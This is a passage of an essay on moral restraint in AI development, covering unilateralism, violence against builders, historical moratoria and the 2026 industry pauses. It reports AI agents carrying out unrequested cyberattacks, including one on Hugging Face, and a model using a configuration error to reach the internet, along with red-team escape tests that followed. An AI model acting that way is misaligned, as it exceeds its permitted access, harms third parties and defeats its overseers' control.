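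She may also be wrong to think she is the safest. Founders know their own good intentions better than their rivals', and if five founders each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong.

The argument is stronger when the rival would continue whatever she did. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought in 1939 that he faced such a rival. He feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb and reasoned that only the threat of another bomb could deter Hitler from using it. Rotblat joined the British project and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. He left that December, after learning late in the year that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. He did not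 give children or descendants as his reason for leaving. By his account, he agreed with his superiors to conceal his moral reason by telling colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) similarly argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices can succeed commercially and other companies copy them. If that works, his presence in the industry makes rivals safer instead of more reckless.

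But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety gains don't justify the race if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find that out. Rotblat had a plain fact to act on, and an AI company is unlikely to get one unless it decides beforehand which findings would make it stop.

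Governments reason in the same way. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Each response gives the other country a reason to hurry.

### From fear to violence

An opponent of the technology may reason like this:

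1. These builders are doing something that may kill my daughter.
2. A parent may use force to stop somebody from killing her child.
3. So I may use force against the builders.

A parent may use force against a man who is attacking her daughter with a knife. But defence justifies force only if the danger is imminent, nothing milder would work, and the force has a real prospect of stopping the attack. Violence against a technology executive most clearly fails the last condition, because his company would appoint a successor, its rivals would carry on, and thousands of people would still know how to build the technology. The danger from the technology is also disputed, unlike the danger from the knife.

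In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, where a small child lived. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail* reports that it set fire to an outside gate and hurt nobody. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He appeared in court in July, when a judge set the date of his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The police did not immediately give a motive, so we can't say that the attacker reasoned as above.

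Altman responded by publishing a photograph of his husband and their child. NewsX's *Who Is Alejandro Daniel Moreno-Gama?* quotes his hope that the photograph might dissuade the next attacker, no matter what that person thought of him. He accepted that much criticism of the industry comes from sincere concern about the stakes and asked for calmer rhetoric and tactics on all sides. His son was therefore a reason for both the people who fear the technology and those who build it to show restraint.

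### The unilateralist's curse

Even calm and well-meaning people will act too often if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. For example, five scientists might each know how to make a dangerous virus and have to decide whether to publish the method. Publication would do more harm than good, but each scientist has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With 20 scientists, it rises to 88%. The scientists who hold back can't prevent the harm, because one publication is enough to cause it.

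Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. Similarly, the person who takes a dangerous step is likely to be the one who most underestimates the harm. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

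Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity that discourages people from acting alone, and they consider several ways to apply it:

- **Deliberate first.** The scientists can share their evidence and arguments before anybody acts, which may reveal the mistake.
- **Learn from other people's restraint.** Suppose publication was as likely to be good as bad at the outset, and each scientist judges correctly 90% of the time. If one favours publication and the other four have independently judged against it, the chance that she is right is only 1 in 730.
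- **Defer to a group decision.** If the five publish only when a majority favours it, at least three must err at once, and the chance of that is about 0.9%.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not an inherent flaw of collective action, because people who know they are fallible can allow for it. Doing so may require much more caution. To keep the group's chance of a mistake at 10%, each of the 20 scientists would have to cut her own chance from 10% to about 0.5%.

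Deferring to others has limits. A vote helps much less if all five scientists rely on the same flawed paper, because they will tend to make the same mistake. Giving everyone a veto can prevent publication that would do good. If each scientist has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one of the five will block it 41% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. An employee who reveals that her factory is poisoning a river usually acts against her colleagues' wishes, and we are often glad that she did.

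If a builder defers to colleagues who all own shares in the company, their agreement that a launch is safe is weak evidence, and most of the people who would bear the risk have no say in the decision. The unilateralist's curse applies to companies too. If ten companies can each launch a system that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of thinking it safe, the chance that at least one launches is about 65%.

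An engineer who refuses to work on the system needs much less agreement from other people than somebody who wants to launch it or attack its builders. Her refusal exposes nobody to a new danger, and others remain free to disagree with her.

### Rules that hold under pressure

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it on the present course, but in two 2008 essays, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* and *Ethical Injunctions*, he defended moral rules that people should keep even when they seem to have found a good exception. He argued that evolution has made people prone to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. Someone who concludes that he must cheat or kill for the common good is therefore more likely to be mistaken than to have found a real exception. Philosophers can stipulate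 that killing one person will certainly save five, but Yudkowsky replied that a human being can never know that.

Suppose, for illustration, that violence is justified in one of every 10,000 cases in which frightened people consider it. Suppose also that they always recognise the justified case, but mistakenly see a justification in 1% of the others. About 99% of the people who conclude that violence is justified are then wrong, and a rule against violence would prevent about 100 wrongful attacks for every justified one it prevented. Fear for a child probably makes these errors more common, because a frightened parent finds it hard to consider the evidence calmly.

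Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers another argument for firm rules, one that does not depend on error rates. Nozick treated rights as side-constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations of rights. On this view, we may not kill an innocent person even to prevent two other murders. An opponent might answer that someone who builds a technology that endangers everybody is not innocent, but that would not justify an attack that also endangered the builder's family or neighbours. Many people who work at AI companies also sincerely believe they are making the technology safer.

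Deception also damages trust. A safety engineer who fakes a test result to delay a launch may get her delay, but if her colleagues find out, they will doubt her next warning even if it is true. A founder who exaggerates a rival's progress to get money or looser rules may start the race she says she fears. Lies are especially damaging in what Sen called the assurance problem, where builders would gladly wait if others did but must be able to believe what their rivals tell them.

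### Can an emergency override the rules?

Most people think such rules have exceptions. Most parents would lie to a murderer who asked where their daughter was hiding. Nozick left open whether side-constraints still hold when breaking them is the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a "supreme emergency", a danger both imminent and catastrophic, can override even the rule against killing civilians. He thought the bombing of German cities was defensible while Britain stood alone against Nazi Germany and had no other way to strike back, but not later, when it had other ways to win.

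Another argument for an exception appeals to expected value, but it assumes that an attack could save everyone. If the one justified attack in the example above would save 8 billion lives, it would outweigh 100 wrongful killings. Yet it is hard to see how violence by one person could stop a technology that several companies and countries are developing. Wrongful attacks would also do harm beyond the deaths they caused. They could discredit lawful critics, make companies more secretive, and give governments a reason to treat people who campaign for safety as a threat.

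Walzer made his case for political communities, and he did not think individuals could also kill innocent people to defend themselves. Yudkowsky also distinguishes between states and individuals. In *Time* in 2023, he called for an international ban on training powerful AI systems and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. The proposal is extreme, but governments would have to argue for such a treaty in public and could warn anyone who broke it, whereas a lone attacker answers to nobody. If the rule against violence allowed exceptions in emergencies, and each frightened person could decide what counted as one, it would restrain almost none of the people it is meant to restrain.

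### Refusal, resignation, warning and protest

Lawful options still have drawbacks, and some work only if many people use them. If an engineer resigns, someone less careful may simply replace her, but her resignation can also make the public aware of her concerns. Alberto credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, with helping to bring worries about AI safety into the mainstream in September 2026.

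Employees who want to warn the public may have signed away the right to do so. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. According to The Hill, they asked AI companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism over risks. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they also wanted protection from retaliation.

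Refusal is more effective when workers at rival companies know that others will refuse too. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their complaint that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". By signing together, the employees showed one another that they supported the same limits.

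People outside the AI companies can campaign for a law that binds everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people endorsed a call by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, to prohibit superintelligence. Many of them could not have influenced an AI company by resigning.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Biologists in the 1970s showed that researchers can collectively hold back from risky work. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned him in 1971 that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

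In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The letter also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

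About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the general moratorium with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. For riskier work, they recommended secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the moratorium for the seven months it lasted. They mainly feared that laboratory workers and the public would catch new infections, so they did not need to appeal to the interests of distant descendants. Their example may be hard to repeat. Berg wrote in 2008 that most of the scientists in this field had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists now worked for companies with commercial interests to protect.

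### The letter and pauses of 2026

AI companies do have such interests. In July 2026 their employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei among the first signatories. The number of signatories had risen to 1,224 by the next day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. According to the letter, society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories were therefore asking for a way to slow down later, and signing did not commit their companies to slow down at once.

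They said openly that no company could step back alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. The ten racing builders in the earlier example were in the same position and also needed an agreement.

Amodei went further in September and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He thought that one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek agreement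 with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

In that essay, Amodei's personal history makes him want the benefits of AI soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. He wants to slow down because of the recent incidents and the speed of progress.

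By then Anthropic had joined OpenAI in suspending some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Later in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

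If safety work steadily reduced the risk by 10% a year, as in the earlier launch examples, 11 days would lower a 20% risk by only 0.06 percentage points. Such a short pause is worthwhile mainly when engineers have particular faults to find and repair, as OpenAI's did. Outsiders also need a way to check the repairs. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, that it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards that they had found in a separate review, but they had not verified this.

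On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on improving later models. Outsiders can't easily judge how much restraint the delay involves, since they don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started.

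On the same day, OpenAI said in an essay credited to Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, that it would sooner abandon superintelligence than build it and let people lose control of their future, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The essay also said that the September pause had brought a real competitive disadvantage. Yet both companies had kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slower pace, the *Washington Post* observed in a report described in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Altman had already said in September that pacing did not mean stopping, in remarks quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

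Altman has also mentioned his children when explaining why people should keep control. In remarks reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he compared people who have lost their agency to AI to Labradors, and rejected that future for himself and his children. He feared a loss of control, which could happen even if everyone survived. Since he wanted to avoid this for himself too, the remark does not show that having children gave him a new reason for restraint.

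### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. The most obvious danger is that only careful builders will pause. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of launching first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a careless rival would run a 20% risk. The overall risk is 12%. If the careful company pauses alone, it might halve its own risk to 5% but cut its chance of launching first to 40%. The overall risk would rise to 14%. If both companies paused and halved their risks, and their chances of launching first stayed the same, the overall risk would fall to 6%.

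A pause may also come too early. Amodei thinks calls for one in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If the public sees a long pause achieve nothing, it may be less willing to support another when researchers could make better use of the time.

Ending a pause can be more dangerous if progress in other areas has continued during it. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, companies that resumed after two years could immediately use four times as much, and they would miss the chance to study the systems in between. Companies might also rush to finish their most dangerous work before a pause began, or governments might move it to secret laboratories where outside evaluators couldn't see it.

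Finally, a pause may be hard to end. Officials have a reason to keep extending it if the public would blame them for a disaster but not for a late cure. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison may be right to wait for a better surgeon but can still die if the hospital keeps postponing the operation.

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, his real objection is that some countries would not stop, and better inspection might answer it. If he would not, because he thinks the benefits are too great to postpone, no amount of inspection will answer his objection.

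The biologists of 1974 avoided several of these dangers by naming the experiments they wanted to stop and calling for a meeting to decide what to do next. A pause in AI training could do both. It would also need reliable inspection, because a company can gain far more by secretly training a powerful model than a biologist could have gained by breaking the moratorium.
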